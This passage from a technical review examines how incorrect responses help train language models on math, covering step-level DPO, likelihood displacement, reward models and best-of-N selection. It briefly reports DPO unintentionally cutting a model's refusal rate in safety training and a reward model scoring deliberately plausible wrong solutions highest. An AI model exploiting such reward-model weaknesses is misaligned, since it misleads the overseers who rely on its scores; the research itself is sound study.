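The same reasoning shows how much the average incorrect response contributes. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, then for responses drawn from the current policy

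$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{incorrect}\big] = \frac{p}{1-p}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta \mid \text{correct}\big]$$

For the apple problem, where three of eight responses are correct, penalising an average incorrect response gives 0.6 times the push of rewarding an average correct one. The factor is 9 at a success rate of 90%. It falls to about 0.05 at a success rate of 5%, because the penalties on many different errors mostly cancel out. Each of the many incorrect responses to a very hard problem therefore carries little usable signal.

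### Assigning credit to single steps

The analysis so far gives every token in a response the same reward. Setlur and colleagues instead ask how much each reasoning step changes the chance of success. They measure this with the step's advantage, which is the change it brings in the Q-value (the chance of reaching the right answer from a partial solution):

$$A(x, y_{1:i-1};\, y_i) = Q(x, y_{1:i}) - Q(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

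Response E computed 4 × 3 = 12 and then added instead of subtracting. Suppose the model solves the problem 37.5% of the time from the start, 75% of the time after "4 × 3 = 12", and never after "20 + 12 = 32". The first step then has an advantage of +0.375 and the second has an advantage of −0.75, although both belong to an incorrect response.

Advantage-weighted reinforcement learning uses these numbers directly. It trains the model on its own steps by next-token prediction and multiplies each step's log-probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$:

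$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})\,\exp\big(A_i/\beta\big)\Big]$$

The best policy for this objective multiplies the old probability of each step by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the step's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose that after "4 × 3 = 12" the model subtracts 75% of the time and always succeeds, and adds 25% of the time and always fails. The advantage is +0.25 for subtracting and −0.75 for adding. With a $\beta$ of 0.3, which Setlur and colleagues used on GSM8K, the probability of adding drops from 25% to about 1.2%.

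Their Theorem 6.1 establishes that DPO on suitable step-level pairs has the same optimum, so a researcher can get the effect of advantage weighting without computing the weights. The proof places three conditions on the pairs:

1. Both sides start from the same partial solution, which the model itself has sampled.
2. The model also samples both candidate next steps from that point.
3. The choice between them is random. The first step becomes the chosen one with a probability equal to the sigmoid of its advantage minus the other's.

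Under the third condition, the correct step in the example should win only 73% of the time, because the advantages differ by 1. If the better step always won, DPO could keep lowering its loss by widening the margin forever, so there would be no finite optimum to match.

Pairs of whole responses don't meet any of these conditions for individual steps. DPO on such pairs penalises correct steps, such as E's "4 × 3 = 12", and rewards every step of the chosen response, including irrelevant or faulty ones. Setlur and colleagues conclude that whole-response pairs imply the wrong advantages.

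However, the theorem also applies if a whole response counts as a single step, and the optimum then favours correct responses. With enough pairs, "4 × 3 = 12" would appear in both preferred and rejected responses, and its penalties would largely cancel out. The case for step-level pairs is therefore that they help a model learn from limited data.

The version of step-level DPO used in most of the paper's experiments does not exactly meet the conditions either, because the full correct solution and the shortened incorrect one may begin differently. So the theorem is a reason to try this design, but it does not guarantee the result.

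### When the estimated credit is wrong

Setlur and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the improvement in success rate over the original model. The bound increases with the number of steps at which a good choice makes a large difference, and decreases when the estimated advantages are too high. The proof also subtracts a term to account for the limited number of training problems. For the single choice between adding and subtracting, with exact advantages, the main term of the bound is 0.17, compared with an actual improvement of 0.24.

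Memorised solutions can lead to overestimated advantages. A model may have learned to associate an irrelevant step with the right answer to one training problem. Continuations from that step then succeed from memory, so the step looks valuable and further training reinforces it. Setlur and colleagues therefore expect incorrect responses to help only before the model overfits its training solutions.

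To make the estimates more reliable, they count a step as successful if at least one of five continuations reaches the right answer. A step from which the model recovers 30% of the time then has a value of 0.83, and the variance of a single estimate falls from 0.21 to 0.14. But for a step with a 5% chance of recovery, the value is 0.23 and the variance rises from 0.05 to 0.18, so the method suits problems that the model already solves fairly often.

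### When the correct response becomes less likely too

Likelihood displacement can be severe. Log-ratios of −4 for the chosen response and −9 for the rejected one give DPO the same margin as +2 and −3, but leave the chosen response with less than 2% of its original probability. If the two responses started at 10% each, almost all of that 20% has moved to responses outside the pair. This is harmless if those responses are other correct solutions, but not if they are new errors.

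Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, asked small language models whether they agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned the models on the preferred answer, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Yes" over "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to as little as 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as "yes". In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" over "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes", the opposite answer.

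The cause is that tokens share the network's internal representation. A token's logit is the product of the token's vector and the hidden embedding, which is a vector for the text so far. Suppose each vector is a single number on a scale from denial to assent, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is +1. A step of that size changes the logits by −3 for "Never", −2 for "No" and +2 for "Yes". The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, as intended, but only the logit for "Yes" increases. Training also adjusts the token vectors in favour of the chosen token, so displacement occurs when the change in the hidden embedding has a larger effect than that adjustment.

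Two conditions therefore send probability to an unwanted third answer: the chosen and rejected answers have similar vectors, and the unwanted answer's vector points along the difference between them. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{+},\; \sum_k h_k^{-} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{+} \Big\|^2$$

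Here $h_k^{+}$ and $h_k^{-}$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means more similar responses and more risk of displacement. The score uses sums, so a rejected response can also score high simply because it is long.

Razin and colleagues list Pal and colleagues, who devised DPO-Positive, among those who had earlier analysed simpler settings, such as pairs that differ in one token. Suppose, for example, that the chosen response reads "= 8 apples left" and the rejected one "= 9 apples left". The model gives "apples" a probability of 0.9 after "8" and 0.6 after "9". Raising the first log-probability pushes the logit of "apples" up by 0.1, and lowering the second pushes it down by 0.4. If the network represents the two contexts so similarly that both pushes act on the same logit, "apples" becomes less likely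 in the correct response too. The step-level pairs of Hwang and colleagues avoid this particular effect because the rejected response stops at the faulty step, so the two responses have no ending in common.

DPO-Positive and the next-token term of Pang and colleagues both act directly to keep the probability of the chosen response from falling. Razin and colleagues show mathematically that adding a next-token term reduces displacement, but in safety training they found that removing the pairs with the highest CHES scores worked better. Plain DPO, meant to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and filtering the pairs prevented the drop. Refusals resemble one another far more than solutions to a math problem usually do, so displacement may be milder in mathematics, except with near-miss negatives.

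### The case that correct responses do the work

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses largely determines what DPO achieves. They assume that the data contain chosen responses from a distribution $\pi_w$ and rejected ones from a distribution $\pi_l$, drawn independently for each prompt. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is then

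$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Where $\pi_w$ is close to zero, the optimum is also close to zero for almost any $\pi_l$. Replacing one kind of bad response with another therefore changes little, as Pan and colleagues found in their experiments.

For math problems, the formula gives a stronger result when the chosen responses are the reference model's correct solutions and the rejected ones are any of its responses, correct or not. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then the same for every correct response and zero for every incorrect one, so for any $\beta$ the optimum is the reference model restricted to its correct responses. RFT has the same target if duplicates are not removed.

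If the rejected responses are always incorrect, however, no response is preferred in one pair and rejected in another. The ratio is then infinite for correct responses and zero for incorrect ones, and the formula no longer determines how to divide probability among the correct solutions. An answer checker produces pairs of this kind, so the theorem fits them less well than it fits human judgements, where the same response can be preferred in one comparison and rejected in another.

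DPO can change the probability of responses that never appear in the data. Probabilities add up to one, so when the chosen and rejected responses both lose probability, responses outside the data must gain it. "Yes" gained probability this way in the experiments of Razin and colleagues. The claim by Pan and colleagues that DPO leaves the probability of such responses unchanged therefore can't hold in general. It is better read as saying that DPO gives no direct signal in favour of a good response that isn't in the data.

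Their analysis of online DPO keeps the chosen responses fixed and draws the rejected ones from the current policy. With a small $\beta$, they find

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla\Big( -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \Big)$$

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses, and the second penalises moving away from the reference model. The rejected responses appear in neither term because penalising a policy's own samples regardless of their quality has no effect on average. In the three-token example, the penalties on "+", "−" and "minus" cancel exactly when each token appears as often as its probability implies.

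The cancellation requires correct responses to appear among the rejected responses as often as the policy produces them. An answer checker removes correct responses from the rejected set, leaving the $p/(1-p)$ push towards correct responses derived above. The theorem therefore shows that rejected responses add nothing if nobody checks them, but it doesn't establish how much checked ones add.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about GRPO. It identifies two simplifications in how researchers apply reinforcement learning to language models. First, the "state" is just the text so far, so the effect of an action is never uncertain. Second, every token in a response receives an equal share of the final reward. Under these assumptions, generating a response amounts to making a single choice from a huge set of possible responses and receiving one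 reward for it.

Samineni and colleagues then simplify GRPO's objective by dropping the penalty for moving away from the reference model, assuming that no token reaches the clipping limits, and grouping the responses by label. This leaves two sums, one over correct responses with a positive weight and one over incorrect responses with a negative weight. They call this filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning and found that it performs about as well as GRPO.

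The simplified objective differs from RFT, despite its name, because RFT keeps only the first sum. On the apple problem, the simplified objective still gives each of the five incorrect responses a weight of −0.77. The argument counts against the idea that GRPO identifies which steps in a solution matter, but it doesn't imply that the incorrect responses are unnecessary.

### Is negative feedback structurally superior?

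In the position paper *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, Cheng (2026) goes further and argues that penalties are better than rewards in principle. Which response is better depends on context and on many criteria at once, so no finite set of comparisons captures it, whereas what is wrong with a response can be broken into discrete errors that people can verify one by one. On this view, each prohibition rules out some possible responses, and after enough prohibitions almost any remaining response is acceptable. Cheng links this to Karl Popper's point that one counterexample refutes a general claim while no number of confirming cases proves it, and cites the results of Zhu and colleagues as evidence.

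The argument has some force for advice or conversation, where a factual error is easier to identify than the best possible reply. Three of its steps fail for math problems with known answers:

- **Verifiability.** The answer checker issues both labels by the same comparison, so "correct" is exactly as discrete and verifiable as "incorrect".
- **Finiteness.** The apple problem has one right answer and endlessly many wrong ones. Learning that 13 is wrong leaves all the others open, while learning that 8 is right settles the matter. Popper's asymmetry concerns general claims, and a final answer is a single case.
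- **Lasting prohibitions.** Cheng assumes that a new prohibition never reopens a region that an earlier one closed. Gradient updates don't work that way. In the three-token example, penalising "+" lowers it from 0.50 to 0.41, and a later penalty on "−" raises it again to 0.47.

Cheng offers no new experiments and accepts that qualities such as helpfulness and creativity may need positive feedback. Cheng gives the same explanation as Zhu and colleagues for why penalties work, which is that probability moves back to responses that were already likely under the model. Because this depends on the model's prior, it supports an advantage for some models but not one inherent to penalties.

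### Predictions that experiments can check

| Comparison | Predicted result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties alone, on strong and weak starting models | Large gains for strong models, small or no gains for weak ones, and decline in long runs | Probability returns to what the model already favoured |
| Rewards alone against penalties alone, with more samples per problem in each update | Rewards alone reduce variety, but less so as the number of samples grows | The two have the same average gradient |
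| Step-level against whole-response pairs | Step-level pairs need fewer problems, unless the starting model has memorised its training solutions | Credit goes to the steps that change the chance of success |
| Similar against dissimilar pairs under plain DPO | The chosen response loses more probability in similar pairs | Similar responses share hidden embeddings |
| Better chosen responses against different rejected ones | The chosen responses matter more | The optimum is near zero wherever chosen responses are rare |

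A comparison of GRPO with training on correct responses also has to control for which problems each method trains on. Chaudhry cites a finding that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding problems for which every response is incorrect. If so, the advantage should disappear when both methods train on the same problems.

The theories conflict most directly over incorrect responses that are almost correct. Setlur and colleagues' analysis implies that a pair is most informative when its two responses diverge at one decisive step. But Razin and colleagues' analysis implies that training on two nearly identical responses is the most likely to lower the probability of both, and a filter based on CHES scores would discard many such pairs.

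## Experiments with reward models trained on correct and incorrect solutions

Unlike RFT, which uses next-token prediction and so needs only text to imitate, a reward model needs incorrect solutions in its training data. If every solution were correct, a reward model trained as a classifier could reach zero loss by labeling everything correct, and one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would have no pairs to compare. Experiments in this area therefore usually compare different choices of incorrect solutions, and much less often test whether to use them.

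A reward model has three main uses. In best-of-N selection, the policy writes N solutions to a problem and the system returns the one with the highest score. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires N solutions for every question. A reward model can also pick the solutions that RFT trains on. Finally, its score can replace the checker's 1 or 0 in reinforcement learning, which allows training on problems whose answers a program can't check. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), for example, includes some hard-to-check problems in its training data and uses a checker and a reward model, AceMath-RM-7B, as its two main baselines.

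### A scorer trained on 100 attempts per problem

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and trained a reward model on it, a year before STaR. They worked at OpenAI with GPT-3 models and called the reward model a verifier. Their recipe has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model on the 7,500 training problems for two passes through the data.
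2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem at a temperature of 0.7 and label each one by its final answer.
3. Train a second model for one pass on these roughly 750,000 solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

The recipe treats each solution as a separate example with its own label instead of pairing correct solutions with incorrect ones, so even a problem that the first model always fails contributes to training. Cobbe and colleagues stopped step 1 after two passes because further training made the solutions too similar, and a set of 100 was then less likely to contain a correct one.

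At test time, the reward model picked the best of 100 solutions. With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter policy and a reward model of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter policy that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain with a 30-fold increase in model size. But writing and scoring 100 solutions with the small models takes, by a rough count, seven times as much computation as writing one solution with the large model.

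With few training problems, the reward model gave no benefit. The researchers believe that it memorised the right answers to those problems before it learned to recognise sound reasoning. Training it to predict correctness after every token, rather than only at the end of the solution, reduced this overfitting.

Two other results suggest that the reward model evaluated solutions only superficially. A large policy with a small reward model did much better than a small policy with a large reward model. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a sign that the reward model relied on "relatively coarse heuristics". Accuracy also rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400 and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an incorrect solution that the reward model scores highly.

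*TinyGSM* (2023) found a different balance between reward model size and policy size with much smaller models that solved GSM8K problems by writing Python programs. Enlarging the reward model from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters improved performance by 7.2%, compared with 5.1% for enlarging the policy by the same amount. The paper also identifies diverse training data as crucial to a good reward model.

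### V-STaR trains the policy and the reward model on different data

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) combined a reward model with repeated RFT. In each of three rounds, the current policy generates 16 solutions to every training problem. The researchers add the correct ones to the policy's training set and fine-tune the pre-trained model on the enlarged set to get the next policy. They also add all the solutions, correct and incorrect, to a second set. After the last round, they pair correct with incorrect solutions from the second set and train the reward model on the pairs with DPO.

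RFT is compatible with using incorrect responses, because the policy never trains on them. The reward model is a language model, and its score for a solution is the probability it assigns to the text. Each token multiplies that probability by a factor below one, so short solutions tend to score higher.

On mathematics, V-STaR improved accuracy by 6 to 17 percentage points over both repeated RFT without a reward model and a reward model paired with a policy that had not gone through RFT. Part of the lead over RFT comes from extra computation at test time, because V-STaR chose among 64 solutions while the RFT models answered once. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among several solutions and needs no reward model, is a fairer comparison. V-STaR did far better than majority voting with up to 64 solutions per problem, although the gap narrowed slightly with larger numbers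 of solutions.

Collecting the data in rounds also helped. A version that drew all 48 solutions at once from the starting model did worse, even though it used the same number of samples. Hosseini and colleagues expect better policies to produce more challenging incorrect solutions, which would improve the reward model. However, the single-round version also had a weaker policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the incorrect solutions.

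On GSM8K, a reward model in the style of Cobbe and colleagues, trained on the same data, did not make good use of more than four candidates, while the DPO version kept improving up to about 16. Both were trained with LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights. The result may not hold when all the weights are trained, since the original reward model of Cobbe and colleagues improved with up to 400 candidates.

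A model trained with DPO can also write solutions, so Hosseini and colleagues tested their reward model as a policy. Its best-of-64 accuracy as a scorer rose substantially within 2,000 updates, but its ability to solve problems began to decline after a few. Likelihood displacement, which makes correct solutions less probable, could explain this pattern.

Filtering the policy's training data with the reward model brought no substantial gain. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, the researchers sampled 64 programs per task and kept the eight highest-scoring correct ones. After three rounds, single-attempt accuracy was 46.3% and best-of-64 accuracy was 53.2%. One likely reason is that the reward model's training pairs each contain one correct and one incorrect solution, so it gets no direct signal about which of two correct solutions is better.

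### How later reward models choose their incorrect solutions

*AceMath* (2024) sampled four responses from each of 14 language models for each of about 350,000 problems, so that the training data would contain different kinds of mistakes. It labelled the responses by comparing them with answers from GPT-4o-mini and dropped problems whose responses were all correct or all incorrect. It then kept six responses per problem, balanced between correct and incorrect; an even split gives nine pairs of one correct and one incorrect response.

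An existing reward model scored all the responses, and the developers drew the six from the 14 highest-scoring correct ones and the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones. This guards against checker errors, since a high-scoring response labelled incorrect may well have a right answer in an unusual format. But incorrect responses that are nearly right also typically score high, so the rule removes some of the most instructive errors along with the mislabelled responses.

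The developers compared this rule with random selection. On a best-of-8 test averaged over seven datasets, the seven-billion-parameter reward model scored 67.41% with the rule and 67.07% without it. The 0.34-point difference is weak evidence that the rule helps, because the developers averaged over 100 random draws of candidates, which doesn't show how much the scores would vary if they retrained the reward model. The rule also has no effect on which incorrect responses are available when a problem has 14 or fewer of them, as easy problems do.

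Other choices mattered at least as much. Replacing the Bradley-Terry loss with ordinary classification lowered the score of the 72-billion-parameter version from 69.53% to 68.66%, and starting from a different model lowered it to 69.09%. Model size also limits how much a reward model can learn from more examples. On college-level problems, reward models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters barely improved with more data, while those with 14 and 32 billion improved more.

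To control for style, the developers added 2,000 multiple-choice problems with short, simple solutions, because the policy writes such solutions when its prompt contains short examples. They also added solutions that AceMath's own policy models, whose outputs the reward model would later score, wrote for 30,000 problems. They did not test these additions separately.

Requiring both labels for every problem creates a risk on hard ones. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates the share of accepted solutions that are actually false positives:

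$$\Psi(\alpha) = \frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the model's solution is sound, $\epsilon$ is the probability that the checker accepts a flawed solution, and $\rho$ is the probability that it accepts any solution. Suppose the checker accepts every sound solution and 2% of flawed ones. If half of the model's solutions are sound, about 2% of the accepted ones are flawed. If only 1% are sound, about 66% of the accepted ones are flawed. Both solutions in a pair from a very hard problem may therefore have faulty reasoning. Human experts who reviewed accepted solutions also found more false positives among problems that had needed more attempts.

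Process reward models, which score individual steps, need examples of incorrect steps. Outcome labels don't identify these because they apply to the whole response. Human labelling is expensive, so researchers look for automatic substitutes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels steps using four wrong answers per problem as a contrast. The model normally generates these answers itself, but if it keeps answering an easy problem correctly, a program creates wrong ones by swapping an operator or flipping a sign. This supplies wrong answers for easy problems, where other methods lack them, although the edited answers may not resemble the model's own mistakes.

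In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a second model to produce the errors. This generator rewrites a correct step from a human-written solution. It receives +1 if the new step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the reward model catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model receives +1 for each right judgement and −1 for each wrong one. Half of its training steps are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the reward model can still detect older kinds of error. In one problem about rolling a die, the generator at first miscounted the odd faces. Later in training, it took a plain average of probabilities where the problem required a weighted one.

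Juneja and colleagues used the reward model to guide four policies on five tests, and reported an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier process reward model, ReST-MCTS. Several averages in their results don't match the scores beside them, and a simple average of those scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. They also found that a larger error generator helped more than a larger reward model. They suggest the larger generator makes a wider range of errors, though the larger model was also from an older series, Llama 2 instead of Llama 3.1.

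The resulting reward model detected an error in a calculus solution that cancelled a factor equal to zero but still reached the right answer. Labels based only on the final answer would miss this error. But the reward model accepted solutions that applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator had difficulty producing errors of this kind. If so, the reward model missed them because too few of its incorrect training examples contained them.

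### A reward model with 99% accuracy on one set of pairs and 81% on another

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a reward model from Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They sampled several responses to each training problem and paired correct ones with incorrect ones. Their loss adds a term to Bradley-Terry:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r(y_w) + r(y_l)\big)^2$$

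The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. The added term penalises the sum of the two scores for being far from zero, so scores of 0.4 and −0.4 give a lower loss than 101.2 and 100.4. A positive score then suggests a correct solution, and scores for different problems become easier to compare.

The reward model scored the correct response higher in 98.89% of 14,181 pairs. Di and colleagues built a second test by sampling correct and incorrect responses to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The reward model's accuracy on these pairs was 81.37%. GPT-4.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reached 72.67%, and Qwen3-4B without the extra training reached 48.45%, slightly worse than guessing.

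Training on pairs clearly helped, but the error rate on the second test was about 17 times as high as on the first. One explanation is that most incorrect responses in the first set were easy to spot, perhaps because of a missing answer or incoherent reasoning. A reward model could then score well by learning signs of poor quality without assessing the mathematics. The two tests also differ in other ways. Memorisation could account for part of the gap if the 14,181 pairs were not held out from training, but Di and colleagues don't state whether they were.

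The paper's illustrated example gives more direct evidence of a weakness, because the reward model scored a wrong solution above a correct one. The correct solution scored +3.21 and an ordinary incorrect one scored −3.13. A third solution, from a model trained to write plausible errors, reached a wrong answer through coherent reasoning and scored +3.34.

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores is the average distance that scores must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance from the scores of correct solutions was 3.70 for ordinary incorrect solutions and 1.12 for deliberately plausible ones. But the error-writing model was trained partly to get high scores from this same reward model. The small distance therefore shows that solutions optimised against the reward model can fool it, but is weaker evidence of how well it would detect subtle errors that arise naturally.

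### What pairwise accuracy predicts

Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. Best-of-N selection depends instead on which solution comes first. Hosseini and colleagues give a formula for the average best-of-k accuracy over all possible choices of k solutions from a fixed set of N:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{j=1}^{N-k+1} c_j\,\frac{\binom{N-j}{k-1}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

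The solutions are sorted from highest to lowest score, and $c_j$ is 1 if the solution in position $j$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the share of choices in which that solution comes first.

Suppose two reward models rank the eight responses to the apple problem, of which A, B and C are correct. Each ranks 12 of the 15 correct-incorrect pairs properly, so both have a pairwise accuracy of 80%:

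| Ranking, highest score first | Best-of-2 | Best-of-4 | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D, E, F, C, G, H | 54% | 79% | 100% |
| H, A, B, C, D, E, F, G | 54% | 49% | 0% |

With two candidates, pairwise accuracy and the policy's success rate fully determine the result. With more candidates, ranking an incorrect solution first hurts the result far more than ranking a correct one in the middle.

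*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models the scores of correct and incorrect responses with separate distributions, and attributes the effect of larger N to competition between their tails. For example, suppose that 5% of incorrect solutions score above every correct one and the rest score below every correct one. Pairwise accuracy is then 95%. If the policy solves the problem 37.5% of the time, best-of-8 accuracy is 76%, but best-of-100 accuracy is only 4%, because a pool of 100 almost always contains at least one of the high-scoring incorrect solutions.

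Published results show a milder version of this decline. *AgentV-RL* (2026) reports that accuracy on a Chinese college-entrance test fell from 43.1% to 39.3% when Math-Shepherd, an older process reward model, selected from 128 candidates instead of 32. With a newer reward model built on Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 57.4% over the same range. Math-Shepherd's pairwise accuracy on RewardBench, a common test, is 94.4%.

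Results in *AceMath* show that the composition of the test pairs makes a large difference. In the mathematics part of RewardBench, each problem has one correct solution written by a person and one incorrect solution from GPT-4. RewardMATH compares a correct solution rewritten by GPT-4 with nine incorrect ones from various models, and the reward model must rank the correct one first.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardMATH | Best-of-8 |
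|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 20B | 95.1% | 34.0% | 61.3% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 94.9% | 37.3% | 62.5% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM, 7B | 78.5% | 51.3% | 66.2% |
| AceMath, 7B | 92.6% | 57.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM, 72B | 96.0% | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| AceMath, 72B | 97.1% | 68.9% | 69.5% |

Majority voting, which uses no reward model, scored 65.0% on the same best-of-8 test. Both InternLM2 models scored lower, despite about 95% accuracy on RewardBench. For these six models, the RewardMATH ranking is the same as the best-of-8 ranking, but the RewardBench ranking is not. Human solutions tend to be shorter than those from language models, so a reward model may tell the two solutions in a RewardBench pair apart partly by style.

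However, the fall from 95% to 37% overstates the difference between the tests, because ranking a correct solution above nine incorrect ones is harder than ranking it above one. If the nine comparisons were independent, a pairwise accuracy of 95% would give a score of 63% on RewardMATH, and a score of 37% would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of about 90%.

There is less evidence on policies trained with a reward model. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems with GRPO and compared three sources of reward. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 80.0% with rewards based on the final answer, 83.0% with the ReST-MCTS reward model and 86.8% with their own reward model. Their model also agreed best with human labels of individual steps. This suggests that a more accurate reward model can produce a better policy, but the comparison covers only two reward models and one policy.

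Pairwise accuracy on a fixed set can't guarantee this result, because training makes high-scoring solutions more common, including incorrect ones that were too rare to appear in the test pairs. Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure the size of score differences or the order among correct solutions, and both affect GRPO's updates. If all eight responses in a group are correct, a reward model will usually still score them slightly differently, and dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, turns even tiny differences into full-sized rewards and penalties.

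## Experiments on fixed datasets: how much data incorrect responses save

Setlur and colleagues reported an eightfold saving in training data in 2024. With a saving of this size, one method might need 16,000 training problems to reach the same test error that another reaches with 128,000. Later work on fixed datasets took up the question they had posed.

### An eight-fold saving, reported in 2024

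GSM8K and MATH each have only about 7,500 training problems. Setlur and colleagues therefore had two stronger models, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, write new problems in the same style, along with solutions. They built training sets of 8,000 to 128,000 problems and used them to train DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama-2-7B, two models with seven billion parameters each. They compared four ways of using the problems:

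- **Teacher solutions.** The model trains on the solutions from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini by ordinary next-token prediction.
- **RFT.** The model fine-tuned on teacher solutions writes 100 solutions to each problem. The pre-trained model then trains on up to four correct, dissimilar ones per problem.
- **Ordinary DPO.** The fine-tuned model trains on pairs of whole responses, one correct and one incorrect.
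- **Step-level DPO.** The researchers take eight incorrect responses per problem and search each one for the step from which the model rarely recovers. The rejected side of the pair ends at that step.

RFT had a lower test error than training on teacher solutions at every dataset size, and its gain was about the same as from doubling the teacher data. Step-level DPO did better still and matched training on eight times as much teacher data. Ordinary DPO, tested on MATH, was no better than training on teacher solutions. Adjusting $\beta$, the setting that keeps the policy close to the reference model, could not fully prevent accuracy from declining. Pairing the responses whose text differed most helped somewhat, but still did worse than step-level DPO.

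The researchers measured how often the model reached the right answer from each point in a solution, to see where the methods differed. Step-level DPO raised this success rate at every step. Ordinary DPO did poorly at the early steps, where a wrong choice does the most damage.

Surprisingly, RFT on a seven-billion-parameter model's own solutions worked better than training on GPT-4 Turbo's. Having several solutions per problem explains only part of this, since RFT was still more than one percentage point ahead with one solution per problem. Setlur and colleagues found that the pre-trained model already gave the self-generated solutions a higher probability. They argue that such solutions are easier to learn and so require less memorisation.

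### What the factor of eight counts

The first factor of two in data savings comes from correct responses alone. Step-level DPO needs about a quarter as much data as RFT.

Even a large saving in data can correspond to a modest gain in accuracy. For fine-tuning on teacher solutions, Setlur and colleagues found that test error falls with the number of problems $D$ approximately as

$$\text{error} \propto D^{-0.15}\ \text{on GSM8K}, \qquad \text{error} \propto D^{-0.05}\ \text{on MATH}$$

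These exponents convert a data factor into a reduction in error:

| Increase in teacher data | Reduction in error, GSM8K | Reduction in error, MATH |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (RFT) | 10% | 3% |
| 4 times (step-level DPO relative to RFT) | 19% | 7% |
| 8 times (step-level DPO) | 27% | 10% |

On MATH, eight times as many teacher solutions would reduce an error rate of 60% to about 54%. The eight-fold factor looks large partly because additional teacher solutions help so little.

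The experiments also used training sets of at most 128,000 problems, so only the sets of 8,000 and 16,000 can be compared directly with eight times as much teacher data. For larger sets, the eightfold factor is an extrapolation.

Finally, the count includes only problems and teacher solutions, not the responses that the smaller model generates. RFT takes 100 samples per problem. Step-level DPO then samples five continuations from each step of eight incorrect responses, which adds 200 per problem if each response has five steps. With 16,000 problems, the smaller model generates about 4.8 million complete or partial responses in place of 112,000 additional teacher solutions.

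The researchers spent about $3,000 on OpenAI credits to generate the synthetic data, and estimate that repeating all their experiments would take about 1,000 hours on machines with eight H100 GPUs. Saving data is a weak reason to use incorrect responses for someone who can buy more problems at that price. It is a stronger reason when new problems with reliable answers are hard to get.

### Faulty steps in correct solutions

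RFT's test error levelled off as the researchers added more correct solutions to the same 8,000 or 16,000 problems, and on GSM8K it eventually rose. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant or incorrect steps that the answer checker can't detect.

In one of their examples, a boy takes 12 marbles out of a jar, loses half of them, takes out 10 more, and then gets 25 from his mother. The model correctly finds that he has 6 + 10 = 16 marbles outside the jar. It then adds 12 to get 28, ignores this result, and adds 25 to 16 to reach the right answer, 41. Next-token training raises the probability of the useless step along with the rest. On a new problem, the model may take a similar useless step and fail to recover from it.

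To test this explanation, the researchers made the flaw more common. They picked out steps in incorrect responses that usually led to wrong answers, and inserted those steps at random places in correct solutions. All the solutions still ended in the right answer, so the checker would have accepted them. A model trained on them did worse than the model that had generated the solutions. Step-level DPO on the weaker model's responses then raised accuracy by more than six percentage points.

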